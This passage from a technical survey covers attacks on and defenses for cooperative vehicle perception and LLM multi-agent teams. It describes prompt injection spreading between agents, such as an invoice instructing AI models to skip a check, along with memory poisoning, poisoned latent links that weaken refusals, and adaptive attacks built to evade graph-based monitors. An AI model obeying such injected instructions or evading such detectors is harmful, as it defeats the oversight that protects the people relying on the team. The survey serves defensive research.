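Zhang, Jin and colleagues propose Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), a defense in which honest vehicles check each other's surroundings. Each vehicle shares a simple map that marks every area as free, occupied or unknown. Areas that are out of range or hidden behind an object are marked unknown, so a vehicle that cannot see a place does not contradict one that can.

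The receiver first looks for areas that one vehicle marks as free and another as occupied. It then merges the maps, drops the conflicting areas unless its own sensors cover them, and compares the result with the detected boxes. If $Y$ is the area inside the boxes, $F$ the free area and $O$ the occupied area, it raises an alarm when either

$$Y\cap F \qquad\text{or}\qquad O\setminus Y$$

contains a large enough region. The first is a detected object on free ground, and the second is an occupied place without a detected object.

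In the simulated scenarios, CAD caught 81% to 84% of the targeted attacks, with false-alarm rates of 2.0% to 5.6%. The researchers' summary gives a detection rate of 91.5%, which is higher than any of their detailed results for these attacks. The false-alarm rate rose to about 14% for pedestrians, because small errors in the maps matter more for small objects. More than 80% of false alarms were for places more than 60 meters from any honest vehicle.

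The whole check took 92 milliseconds, just within the LiDAR's 100-millisecond cycle. Each map is about 10 kilobytes, but vehicles would have to agree to send this extra message. In the recordings from MCity, CAD raised the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking.

These tests assumed that the attacker adjusts its own map to match its false data. An attacker could also create conflicts deliberately to make the receiver drop parts of the merged map. But the receiver keeps whatever its own sensors show, and a conflict with that data exposes the attacker.

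CAD cannot detect a false object in an area that no honest vehicle can see. Such areas were rare in these scenarios, where honest maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 meters of the victim and 95.6% within 30 meters. They would be more common on an empty road with one hostile partner, where the victim's own map is the only honest one.

### Attacks that move a car by half a meter

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack designed to stay below the thresholds of these defenses. The attack shifts the apparent position of a car that the victim can see by at most 0.5 meters in each frame, without adding or erasing any cars. Over several frames, the shifts cause the victim's software to calculate that the car is changing lanes, and the victim may brake for it.

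CAD requires a conflict of about 2.7 square meters before it raises an alarm. A false car 4 meters long and 2 meters wide on an empty road produces a conflict of 8 square meters. If the attacker instead moves a real car of this size 0.5 meters sideways, the box covers only 2 square meters of free ground, which is too little to trigger the alarm. Defenses that compare whole feature maps do no better, because the attack changes only about 50 of roughly 140,000 locations.

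The table shows how often each defense caught the attack at thresholds that gave 5% false alarms. Random guessing would catch 5%. LUCIA compares whole feature maps and gives less weight to partners whose maps differ from the rest. PoseGuard is the researchers' own defense.

| Defense | Single frames, shifts of 0.5–2 m, simulated | Driving scenarios, up to 0.5 m per frame, simulated | Driving scenarios, up to 0.5 m per frame, real roads |
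|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 47–73% | 5–13% | 6–7% |
| LUCIA | 7–10% | 5–9% | 4% |
| MADE | 8–9% | 7–8% | 6% |
| PoseGuard | 96–99% | 58–84% | 49–53% |

ROBOSAC and MATE, the trust method mentioned earlier, caught at most 5% in single frames.

The danger to traffic is less certain than the failure of the defenses. An attacker with full knowledge of the victim's prediction software made the shifted car appear likely to come within 3 meters of the victim in 25 to 46% of simulated scenarios, but in only 11% of those from real roads. In simulations where the cars could react, the attack caused unnecessary braking in 9 of 12 cases. In another ten cases, it made an approaching car appear farther from the victim's lane, which increased the risk of a collision in four.

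PoseGuard checks only objects that could affect the vehicle's driving. If the joint result for such an object differs from what the vehicle's own sensors detect, PoseGuard compares the partners' features in the small area around it. An attacker's features stand out there because the attacker has to amplify them by a factor of up to 3 to outweigh those of honest vehicles. The comparison takes less than 5 milliseconds.

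An attacker that knows about PoseGuard can leave out the amplification. In the single-frame tests on simulated data, this version moved the car close to the intended position in 42 to 68% of cases, and PoseGuard caught only 9 to 15% of the attempts. The researchers say the contest between attack and defense is still open. *GLST* (2026), published two months later, proposes a defense against several attackers that inject stealthy features together. In Zhang, Zhang and Mao's tests, a second attacker raised the average IoU between the detected box and the attackers' intended position from 0.53 to 0.62, while a third raised it only to 0.64.

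## Protecting teams of language-model agents

Connected vehicles exchange measurements, so a false message can only misinform the receiver, but language-model agents exchange text, which can also contain instructions. Each agent runs on a large language model, a program that continues the text it is given. That text includes the agent's role, its task and its teammates' messages, and nothing forces the model to treat the messages only as information.

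### False claims and embedded commands

Suppose a team of agents handles invoices. A reader extracts the amount, a checker compares it with the contract, and a payer sends the money. If the reader reports $900 instead of $600, the checker can discover this false claim by looking at the contract. But the invoice might also contain an instruction for AI assistants to skip the check. If the reader copies this instruction into its message, the checker may obey it and pass it on to the payer. This attack, called prompt injection, can spread through honest agents.

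False claims also spread, because agents repeat the claims they believe. One corrupted message in the first round of discussion can become five by the third. A corruption budget of $C=1$ is then too low, even though only one agent was attacked.

A false claim can also get faulty work past a check, even without a command. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) took a faulty program and added a comment that the bug had been corrected. This could mislead all six of the agent systems they studied into accepting the code.

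Attackers can tamper with an agent's instructions, its stored memory (memory poisoning), the output of a tool such as a web search (a tool attack), or a message on its way between agents (communication hijacking). Signing messages exposes only communication hijacking.

### Chains, stars and fully connected teams

In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others. In a fully connected team, every agent can message every other agent. A tree is a star whose outer agents have subordinates of their own.

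Huang and colleagues compared six existing systems, which they classed as linear (agents work in a chain), flat (agents all talk to each other) or hierarchical (a higher-level agent judges the work of others). The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging texts. The researchers made one agent at a time faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors directly into its messages. The table gives average scores out of 100, first for rewritten instructions and then for inserted errors.

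| Structure | GPT-3.5, no fault | GPT-3.5, faulty agent | GPT-4o, no fault | GPT-4o, faulty agent | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55.6 | 38.2 / 38.3 | 67.2 | 30.1 / 44.1 | 23.7 points |
| Flat | 54.4 | 43.9 / 40.3 | 67.5 | 56.9 / 60.5 | 10.5 points |
| Hierarchical | 53.0 | 46.6 / 48.1 | 67.8 | 60.8 / 64.0 | 5.5 points |

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchies to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of an answer, while the next agent in a chain sees only one. However, they tested just two systems per structure, and the systems also differ in their roles and number of agents. A more controlled test compared a star and a fully connected team, with four agents each, on the arithmetic puzzles. The star lost 6 and 8 points, and the fully connected team lost 8 and 12. There were only 50 puzzles, each worth 2 points, so these losses differ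 by only one or two puzzles.

In the main comparison, the faulty agent was also never the one at the top of the hierarchy. Corrupting an agent that assigns work did more damage. In MetaGPT, a linear system that imitates a software company, a faulty product manager reduced the programming score from 50.0 to 22.0, while a faulty programmer reduced it to 26.8. A hierarchy therefore helps most if the designer can protect the agent in charge.

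More links can also spread an attack faster. In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted attackers in teams that answered commonsense questions together. Over three rounds of discussion with the model DeepSeek-V3, the share of agents giving wrong answers rose from 24% to 55% in teams linked in a chain and from 25% to 74% in teams linked in a star. With GPT-4o, it rose by about 12 percentage points in both. A central agent can stop an error by comparing answers, but if it believes the attacker, it passes the error to everyone.

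### Marking and separating untrusted text

The simplest precaution is to label each incoming message as a teammate's report and instruct the receiving agent not to follow commands inside it. But the label is only text, so the agent may still obey those commands, and an attacker can imitate the label.

Separation relies less on the model's judgment. The agent that reads untrusted text gets no tools, and it may pass on only answers in a fixed format. If an agent that reads invoices can send only an amount and a date, its message can't contain a command. It can still send the wrong amount, and the team loses any information that doesn't fit the format.

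A mark can also carry evidence about the message. Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, label each message with the confidence of the model that wrote it. At every token, the model assigns a probability $p(v)$ to each possible token $v$, and the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

measures its uncertainty. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is about 0.06. The system averages the highest entropies in the message and converts the result into a confidence score. It then either withholds messages with low scores or shows the score to the receiver with an instruction to discount uncertain content.

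Zhang and colleagues report that this made teams more robust across several models, datasets and team structures. The score differs from senders' stated confidence ratings, which an attacker can invent. But the system needs the token probabilities of every sender's model, so it offers little protection against an outside agent that runs on the attacker's own computer. The score also becomes less useful once honest agents repeat the false content, because their messages become harder to tell apart from the attacker's. This happens sooner in densely connected teams.

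### Reviewers and the right to challenge

Many agents are set up to do only their own task, even when they could recognize a teammate's mistake. Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. The Challenger adds a line to every agent's instructions that allows it to question the messages it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts all messages, checks them and corrects errors.

They tested both on Self-collaboration, a linear system in which an analyst, a programmer and a tester write short programs. The table gives the percentage of 164 programming problems that the system solved with GPT-3.5.

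| | No defense | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Rewritten instructions | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Inserted errors | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

Together, the two methods recovered 96% of the accuracy lost to rewritten instructions and 93% of the accuracy lost to inserted errors, and they did not reduce accuracy when nothing had been corrupted. They require extra computation because the Inspector has to read every message and the Challenger can prolong the discussion.

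Programs are unusually easy to check. Self-collaboration also runs its code through a compiler, which rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language, however convincing a teammate's message is. Inserted errors that broke these rules hardly lowered the score, even without a reviewer (from 76.2% to 75.6%). Errors that left the code valid but wrong lowered it to 40.9%.

Reviewers did much worse against attackers that argue for a wrong answer. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two methods separately on other tasks. The table gives the attack success rate in a chain, where lower is better.

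| Attack | No defense | Challenger | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, commonsense questions | 52.0% | 44.4% | 50.7% |
| Prompt injection, general knowledge | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.0% |
| Prompt injection, mathematics | 24.7% | 41.0% | 39.7% |
| Tool attack | 44.0% | 45.0% | 18.3% |
| Memory poisoning | 29.3% | 32.7% | 31.3% |

The Inspector helped a great deal against tool attacks, perhaps because an unexpected command to use a tool is easy to recognize. In mathematics, both methods made the attack more successful, possibly because agents told to challenge each other also challenge correct answers. Yan and colleagues were promoting their own defense, but the gap between the two studies is too large for tuning alone to explain. A reviewer is most useful when it has an independent way to check the answer.

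### Detectors that cut a suspect's links

G-Safeguard, the defense of Wang and colleagues, looks for attackers in the pattern of the whole conversation. After each round, it proceeds as follows:

1. It converts every agent's messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
2. It builds a graph in which the agents are nodes and the messages between them are edges.
3. A graph neural network combines each agent's embedding with those of its neighbors and outputs the probability that the agent is under attack.
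4. The system removes all outgoing links of the agents it flags. They can still receive messages but no longer influence anyone.

The network learns from labeled examples of attacked conversations. Wang and colleagues generated the examples with teams of GPT-4o-mini agents and then applied the detector to other models. The next table shows results for star-shaped teams. The attack success rate here is the share of agents that behave wrongly, so it includes ordinary mistakes and is above zero even before the agents have read each other's messages.

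| Model | Questions: start | After 3 rounds | With G-Safeguard | Tool attack: start | After 3 rounds | With G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.1% | 48.8% | 29.1% | 2.7% | 40.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.6% | 41.0% | 29.1% | 0.8% | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.9% | 55.6% | 34.0% | 49.1% | 70.7% | 49.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.0% | 56.9% | 30.3% | 6.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
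| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.7% | 74.4% | 29.1% | 17.9% | 67.9% | 25.0% |

On commonsense questions, the detector kept the error rate close to its starting level for every model. After training on teams of eight agents, it also worked in teams of up to 80, and with 65 agents it reduced the attack success rate from 50.8% to 11.5%. But the tool attack on Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded more often with the defense than without it, and the same happened in chains, trees and random networks.

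The detector makes no calls to a language model, so it uses no extra tokens. Its main drawback is the cooperation lost when it flags an honest agent. Cutting off an agent in the middle of a chain separates the agents before it from those after it, and cutting off the center of a star isolates every agent. Wang and colleagues' main results all come from teams under attack, so they don't show how often the detector would flag an agent in an honest team. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the detector acts only after some agents are already compromised.

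Several successors try to work without labeled attacks. BlindGuard learns what normal conversations look like and flags deviations, and XG-Guard does the same for whole sentences and single tokens. Tests by other groups have been less favorable than the original ones. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) applied BlindGuard to recommendation systems whose agents have different roles, and found that it moderately reduced contamination of the agents that represent users. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) measured XG-Guard's AUC in five tests and found that it ranged from 0.37 to 0.88, with an average of 0.58, only slightly better than chance. The paper also reports that a guard trained on one operator's teams doesn't transfer to another's, although it does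 so to support a competing method.

PropGuard, from Yan and colleagues, repairs the conversation instead of cutting links between agents. A small network first estimates which agents are suspicious in which rounds. Starting from the most suspicious ones, an inspector agent follows the messages to find how far the harmful content has spread. The system then corrects the earliest harmful step, for example by cleaning a memory entry, and has the agents redo the steps that depended on it. When agents were arranged in a chain, PropGuard lowered the average success rate of the five attacks from 38.1% to 9.9%, while G-Safeguard lowered it to 20.9%. Redoing steps requires new calls to the model, and the inspector learns from simulated attacks whose true path is known.

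### Simulating a message before delivery

Cutting a link between agents after the harm is done can't undo a payment or recover leaked data, so SAIGuard checks a message before the receiver reads it. It represents each agent by an embedding of its role, memory, tools and history, and adds the new message to the receiver's representation. A two-layer graph neural network then simulates two rounds of discussion, which takes much less computation than running the language models.

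A decoder that has seen only normal conversations tries to reconstruct the result, and a large error suggests an attack. To set the threshold, *SAIGuard* takes the errors $S$ from normal conversations and calculates

$$\tau = \mathrm{median}(S) + 3 \times 1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}(S),$$

where MAD is the median distance of the errors from their own median. If the median is 0.20 and the MAD is 0.02, the threshold is about 0.29. The system applies one such threshold to each agent and another to the whole team.

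The tests used eight GPT-4o-mini agents and three attacks at a time. The table shows the attack success rates, averaged over chain, tree, star and random networks. Accuracy is the share of tasks the team completed under attack.

| Defense | Prompt injection | Tool attack | Memory poisoning | Hijacked messages | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 54.1% | 51.2% | 14.0% | 63.8% |
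| G-Safeguard | 9.4% | 18.1% | 39.7% | 2.3% | 79.5% |
| BlindGuard | 12.5% | 28.1% | 39.8% | 0.8% | 76.1% |
| XG-Guard | 9.1% | 17.5% | 39.0% | 0.5% | 80.1% |
| SAIGuard | 8.5% | 9.6% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 89.8% |

On average, SAIGuard reduced attack success from 34.6% to 5.4%. Part of its advantage over G-Safeguard is that it replaces a detected malicious prompt with a harmless one, so the agent can be useful to its team again, while G-Safeguard can only silence the agent. The comparison is fair if the attacker only inserted malicious text into an honest agent's input. If the attacker controls the agent's software, there is no harmless prompt to restore, and these results are little evidence of how well SAIGuard would work.

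The simulation also seems to matter less than the method's name suggests. In the memory-poisoning test, removing the simulated discussion lowered the detector's F1 score only from 98.7% to 96.0%. *SAIGuard* doesn't report the team's accuracy without an attack or how long the checks take, so it is unclear how much holding back every message for inspection slows the team or reduces its accuracy.

### Attackers that write ordinary-looking messages

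Zhang and colleagues argue that graph detectors have scored well because the attackers in the tests were easy to spot. These attackers wrote long, insistent arguments, while the honest agents exchanged short statements about the task. A detector can tell the two apart without learning how much honest messages can vary.

Their proof is short. Suppose a detector gives each embedding a score and accepts everything above 0. If every honest message scores at least $\gamma$, and the score can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then the detector must accept every message within

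$$\frac{\gamma}{L}$$

of an honest one. With $\gamma=2$ and $L=4$, an attacker is safe anywhere within 0.5 of an honest message. Training on obvious attacks tends to produce a large $\gamma$, because the detector can easily give honest messages high scores. Better results in training can therefore leave more room for an attacker.

The researchers then built three adaptive attacks on this principle. One attacker changes its position a little in each round, another surrounds a short false instruction with text that resembles honest messages, and a third provokes disagreement so that the honest messages vary more. All three reduced the separation between the embeddings of honest and corrupted messages. Detectors such as G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN, a related method that also tracks changes over time, depend on this separation. SAIGuard also uses embeddings, so it probably has a similar weakness,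 but its developers tested only fixed attacks. The faulty agents in Huang and colleagues' study tried to hide their errors but did not adapt to the Challenger or the Inspector.

### Voting without discussion

A team can prevent corrupted messages from spreading by having each agent answer the question alone and using a simple program to count the answers. If more than half of the agents are honest and correct, the majority vote is right whatever the others write. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves this for tasks with a fixed set of answers. A related guarantee doesn't require knowing the correct answer. If the leading answer would be more than $2C$ votes ahead without an attack, $C$ corrupted agents can't change the outcome, since each can shrink the lead by at most two votes, by switching from the leader to the runner-up. With seven agents and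 $C=2$, the outcome is safe if the vote without an attack would be six to one, but not if it would be five to two.

These are certificates in the same sense as the one for voting over subsets of messages, and they hold against adaptive attackers. However, they depend on the agents being isolated from one another. If all seven agents read the same web page, a single command injected into it may give the attacker control of all seven votes.

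*The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that no rule for counting final answers can withstand a corrupted majority if it treats all agents and all answers alike, because such a rule can't distinguish a false majority from a true one. The paper proposes that agents instead write one answer together, each adding a fixed number of tokens per turn. Suppose an honest turn increases the correct answer's lead by 0.3 on average, and a corrupted turn reduces it by 0.2. With three honest agents and four corrupted ones, each cycle still increases the lead by an average of $3\times0.3-4\times0.2=0.1$. The proof for this method assumes that corrupted turns do less damage than honest turns repair. This may be true of the models tested, but nothing guarantees that it holds against every attacker.

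*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) presents a method that lets agents talk but corrects suspicious sentences, then excludes the agents it has identified as malicious from the final vote. Excluding the wrong agents can backfire. For example, if four of seven agents are honest and the system removes two of them along with one attacker, the vote is tied at two to two.

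Isolation also prevents agents from dividing up a problem, which is the reason for having a team. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) compares the two approaches on the problem of deciding whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Agents that communicate can each count one section and combine the results, so the number of agents needed grows in proportion to the string's length. If agents can't communicate and each can write only a short calculation, a majority vote needs a number of agents that grows almost exponentially with the length. Isolated voting suits questions that one agent could answer alone, and it requires every voter to produce a full answer.

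### When agents share a model

The usual argument for larger votes assumes that agents make mistakes independently. If each of $k$ agents is right with probability $r$ and $k$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{i} r^i(1-r)^{k-i}.$$

For seven agents with $r=0.8$, this is 96.7%, and it approaches 100% as the team grows.

Huang and colleagues point out that most teams use the same model for every agent. Copies of a model are trained on the same data, so they are likely to get the same questions wrong. Suppose each of seven copies has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly. On half of the questions they all give the same answer, and on the other half their errors are independent. The majority is then right only 88.3% of the time. Adding more copies cannot raise this above 90%, because voting cannot correct a mistake that every copy makes.

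Shared mistakes don't always make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose two of seven agents are corrupted and always vote for the same wrong answer, while each of the five honest agents is right 80% of the time. The majority is right 80% of the time if the honest agents always agree, but only 73.7% of the time if they err independently, because at least four of them must be right. The greater danger is that copies of a model, like agents with a shared policy network, have the same weaknesses. A text that deceives one copy will probably deceive the rest, including an Inspector that runs on the same model.

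Tests by Huang and colleagues provide some evidence of shared errors. When two agents debated and a third judged, inserting errors into the messages sometimes improved the outcome, by up to 12.1% on a text-evaluation task with GPT-3.5. The researchers suggest that debaters using the same model can get stuck repeating themselves, and that an obvious error breaks the loop. Using different models should help for the same reason, provided that the weaker ones are still right more often than not.

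The filter of Lee and colleagues is also less reliable when agents share a model, because it depends on each receiver's own ratings of its neighbors' answers, and agents with the same model may all misjudge the same answer. Lee and colleagues tested the filter only in teams of seven or nine agents and against one fixed type of attacker.

Corrupted agents can block a decision as well as steer it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), language-model agents negotiated a common number while a fixed share of them misbehaved. In most failures, the agents reached no agreement rather than agreeing on a bad value. The paper cites a 2025 study by Wolf and colleagues in which a single deceptive agent cancelled the benefit of combining several models.

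### Agents that exchange hidden vectors

Writing and reading text takes time, so some newer teams have their agents send each other hidden states instead, which are the lists of numbers that their models compute internally. This is called latent communication. Different models represent information differently, so a small trained network, called a link, translates the sender's hidden states into a form that the receiver's model can process, without changing either model.

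In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (September 2026) compared latent links between agents with text. They built three teams from small open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters: a pair of agents, a chain of three, and two experts reporting to a summarizer. They trained the links only on harmless mathematics problems. They measured harmful compliance, a score from 0 to 100 for how far a team carries out dangerous requests that it should refuse.

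| Team | Channel | Harmful compliance | Mathematics | Science questions | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | Text | 4.4 | 51.5% | 33.7% | 729 | 2.65 s |
| | Latent | 31.1 | 65.3% | 35.7% | 511 | 1.96 s |
| Chain of three | Text | 3.2 | 58.3% | 26.6% | 1,042 | 2.30 s |
| | Latent | 31.7 | 59.5% | 30.2% | 501 | 1.84 s |
| Experts and summarizer | Text | 12.5 | 80.6% | 34.7% | 1,123 | 8.44 s |
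| | Latent | 20.8 | 76.8% | 43.2% | 532 | 3.34 s |

The links saved 30 to 53% of the tokens and usually improved accuracy, but they also made the teams less safe, even without an attacker. In the two-agent team, the probability that the receiver began its answer with a refusal was 0.84 with text messages and 0.29 with latent ones. The researchers suggest that training on harmless tasks rewards the links for making the receiver answer and never for letting it refuse.

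An attacker who can influence the links can do much more harm. Making one in ten training examples harmful raised the average score from 27.9 to 58.2. In the chain, changing only the last link was as effective as changing both. Text filters and reviewers can't read these messages, so a defender has to judge the link by the final answers.

Huzaifa and colleagues' repair method retrains the links on that basis. For each request, the team produces several answers, and the training shifts the links towards those with above-average rewards. For a dangerous request, the reward for answer $y$ is

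$$R = \big(-c(y) - J(y) + s(y)\big)\,\min\!\left(\tfrac{|y|}{64},\,1\right).$$

Here $c$ is 0 if the answer opens with a common refusal phrase and 1 otherwise, $J$ is another model's rating of how fully the answer complies, and $s$ is the share of the answer's letters that are Latin, which discourages gibberish. The last factor reduces the reward for very short answers. A full refusal of sufficient length gets a reward of 1, and full compliance gets −1. Harmless problems with known solutions alternate with the dangerous requests, so the links can't succeed by making the team refuse everything.

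The researchers repaired links damaged by poisoned training data, by direct training on harmful answers, or by reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. The table gives averages over the three teams, with the value before the repair first.

| Condition | Harmful compliance | Mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6.7 | 63.5% | 31.7% |
| Latent, no attack | 27.9 | 67.2% | 36.4% |
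| Poisoned data, before and after repair | 58.2 → 4.6 | 46.7% → 70.6% | 32.5% → 34.3% |
| Direct training, before and after repair | 75.6 → 1.9 | 30.7% → 65.0% | 28.5% → 32.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, before and after repair | 76.9 → 7.8 | 71.0% → 66.7% | 33.6% → 34.5% |

Repaired links were safer than links that nobody had attacked, and on average about as safe as text. A designer could therefore apply the same training to new links before using them. But the accuracy tests contain only mathematics and science questions, so they wouldn't show whether a team had started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

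Each experiment also ended with the repair. An attacker who could still change the links or their training data could attack again, which the researchers did not test. They measured how the agents handled dangerous requests from users, not false information from teammates. A repaired link would still pass on a corrupted sender's wrong answer.

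## Measuring what a defense costs and whether it works

A defense can stop an attack and still leave a team worse off, because it may also discard or distort honest messages. A designer has to measure the team with and without the defense, both under attack and when nobody attacks. The designer also needs results for a team whose agents never communicate, since if the defended team scores lower than this one, the defense is worse than ignoring every message.

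### Five scores and two cost measures

The test uses the same task, threat model and starting positions throughout:

1. Train a team without a defense and measure its clean performance, $U_0$.
2. Train an attacker against this team and measure the attacked performance, $U_1$.
3. Add the defense, retrain the team if the defense requires it, and measure clean performance again, $D_0$.
4. Train a new attacker against the defended team and measure the attacked performance, $D_1$.
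5. Train a team to work without messages and measure its performance, $S$.

The retained communication benefit is the share of the gain from communicating that remains once the defense is on:

$$\frac{D_0-S}{U_0-S}.$$

A value of 1 means that the defense costs nothing when nobody attacks. At 0, the team might as well not communicate.

The break-even attack rate is the share of episodes that must be under attack before the defense pays off. If attacks occur in a share $q$ of episodes, the undefended team scores $(1-q)U_0+qU_1$ on average and the defended team scores $(1-q)D_0+qD_1$. The two are equal at

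$$q^*=\frac{U_0-D_0}{(U_0-D_0)+(D_1-U_1)}.$$

Here $U_0-D_0$ is the clean loss and $D_1-U_1$ is the attacked gain. If a defense loses 1 point without an attack and gains 9 points under attack, it raises the average score when more than 10% of episodes are under attack. A designer who worries more about rare disasters than about the average may want the defense even if attacks are less frequent than that.

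### A worked example with exploring robots

Mitchell and colleagues tested six simulated robots that try to visit every free cell of a 24 × 24 grid as quickly as possible. In the attacked version, one robot tries to cover as much of the area as it can by itself and has learned to mislead the others through its messages. The score, $p_0$, is the percentage of the free area covered after 58 steps. A perfect team would have just finished by then, with each robot covering about 16.7%.

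The table gives the average $p_0$ for each cooperative robot, with standard deviations:

| | No attack | Attacker unaware of the defense | Attacker trained against the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 12.0 ± 3 | – | 5.8 ± 3 |
| Confidence weights | 11.7 ± 3 | 11.3 ± 3 | 8.3 ± 3 |
| Median | 8.5 ± 4 | – | 8.4 ± 4 |
| No communication | 7.6 ± 5 | – | – |

In the first row, the attacker trained against the undefended team. The confidence weights are those of the Gaussian-process filter described earlier.

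Communication adds 4.4 points (12.0 − 7.6). The median keeps 0.9 of them, a retained benefit of about 20%, while the confidence weights keep 4.1, or about 93%. The median loses 3.5 points when there is no attack and gains 2.6 when there is one, so it breaks even at an attack rate of about 57%. The confidence weights lose 0.3 points without an attack and gain 5.5 against the unaware attacker, so they break even at about 5%.

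The confidence weights compare less favorably with the median when each defense faces attackers trained against it. They then score 8.3, about the same as the median's 8.4, and their break-even rate rises to about 11%. They are still the better choice here because they reduce performance much less when nobody attacks.

The standard deviations for single robots are large, but the averages over 100 episodes are more certain. The team as a whole covered 71.9% of the area without a defense and 70.4% with confidence weights, each with a standard deviation of 7 points. If the episodes are independent, the difference of 1.5 points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 3.4. The weights may therefore not reduce coverage at all, or may reduce it by more than twice the estimate. The larger reduction would raise the break-even rate from 5% to about 9%. The same calculation gives a range of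 about 8% to 30% for the median's retained benefit.

The result also depends on when the designer measures it. After 345 steps, the time one perfect robot would need to cover the area alone, all four teams had covered nearly everything when nobody attacked, scoring 16.3 to 16.4 points per robot. Messages helped the team cover the area faster but not more thoroughly, so by then they no longer gave an advantage, and using the median did not lower the score. Against attackers trained to beat each defense, the team using the median scored 14.4 and the team using confidence weights scored 13.4. A team with plenty of time might therefore prefer the median.

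The score should also leave out the attacker, because its own performance can make an attack look helpful. With the median, the whole team's coverage after 58 steps rose from 50.9% without an attack to 55.9% with one, because the selfish robot covered far more than the cooperative robot it replaced.

Finally, the retained benefit depends heavily on the score of the team without communication. That team scored 7.6 points, barely more than the 7.4 scored by robots that moved at random with a preference for unvisited cells. If better training raised the team's score to 9, the median would be worse than no communication.

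### Training the attacker against the defense

Performance under attack is meaningful only if the attacker could adapt to the defense. The designer should freeze the finished defense and train a new attacker against it, as Xue and colleagues did when they exposed the weakness of their filter. The attacker should know the defense's networks and settings. Training can get stuck, so the designer should repeat it from several random starts and report the result for the most harmful attacker, not the average.

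Testing two defenses against the same attacker can reverse their ranking. In their picture task, Mitchell and colleagues compared their full filter with a simple one that judges each message separately. The table shows how much each attacker raised the honest agents' loss, a measure of their classification errors, above its level without an attack:

| | Attacker trained against the simple filter | Attacker trained against the full filter |
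|---|---|---|
| Simple filter | 0.312 | 0.106 |
| Full filter | 0.008 | 0.148 |

The fair comparison is between each filter's result against its own attacker. These results are 0.312 for the simple filter and 0.148 for the full filter, so the full filter roughly halves the damage. Comparing both filters against a single attacker would be misleading, because the simple filter looks better against the attacker in the last column, while the full filter looks almost perfect against the other.

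An attacker that knows the defense should do at least as much harm as one that does not know it, because it could always use the same attack. Comparing the two can therefore show whether the attacker was trained properly. The robot test passes this check, since the attacker that knew about the confidence weights lowered the score to 8.3 and the unaware one lowered it only to 11.3. An adaptive attacker that does less harm than random messages has failed to learn, so its results are not evidence that the defense works.

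The designer should also test the defense with more corrupted messages than the $C$ it allows for. With one more corrupted sender than expected, Mitchell and colleagues' filter lost most of its protection, while Sun and colleagues' voting method still did better than no defense. A designer who is unsure of $C$ may prefer a defense that fails gradually.

### Choosing the victim, the messages and the moment

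An attacker that can alter only a few messages must choose them well. Standen and colleagues make this choice using gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in a message would affect the attack's objective $L$. For the message from agent $j$ to agent $i$, they calculate

$$P_{ij}=\sum_k \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{j\to i,k}}\right|,$$

where $m_{j\to i,k}$ is the message's $k$-th entry. The attacker selects the messages with the highest values for each receiver and adds up these values. It then picks the receiver with the largest total as its victim, and attacks only when this total exceeds a threshold.

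Attacks are usually designed to make the agent's preferred action less likely. If an agent expects returns of 10, 9.8 and 2 from three actions, such an attack may push it from the first to the second, which lowers its expected return by only 0.2. Standen and colleagues' maximum objective targets the worst action, which would lower the expected return by 8 but may be harder to achieve. Their weighted objective weights every action in proportion to how much expected return the agent would lose by taking it, so the third action here gets about 98% of the weight.

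In a version of Predator Prey with diagonal moves, the team earned 35.6 points without an attack. When the researchers attacked about three quarters of the time steps, using the usual objective and randomly chosen messages, the score fell to 27.3. It fell to 20.8 when they switched to the weighted objective, and to 17.1 when they also ranked the messages.

Timing mattered most in the large version of Traffic Junction. The table compares the gradient method, which used the weighted objective, with three existing rules for choosing the victim and when to attack, which used the usual objective and random messages. Without an attack, there were 0.14 collisions per episode.

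| Rule for choosing when to attack | Attacked steps on which the action changed | Collisions, about 25% of steps attacked | About 50% | About 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gradients | 99% | 13.6 | 17.3 | 15.3 |
| Large gap between the best and worst action | 96% | 8.1 | 15.2 | 22.0 |
| High value of the best action | 100% | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| High ratio of the best value to the worst | 100% | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

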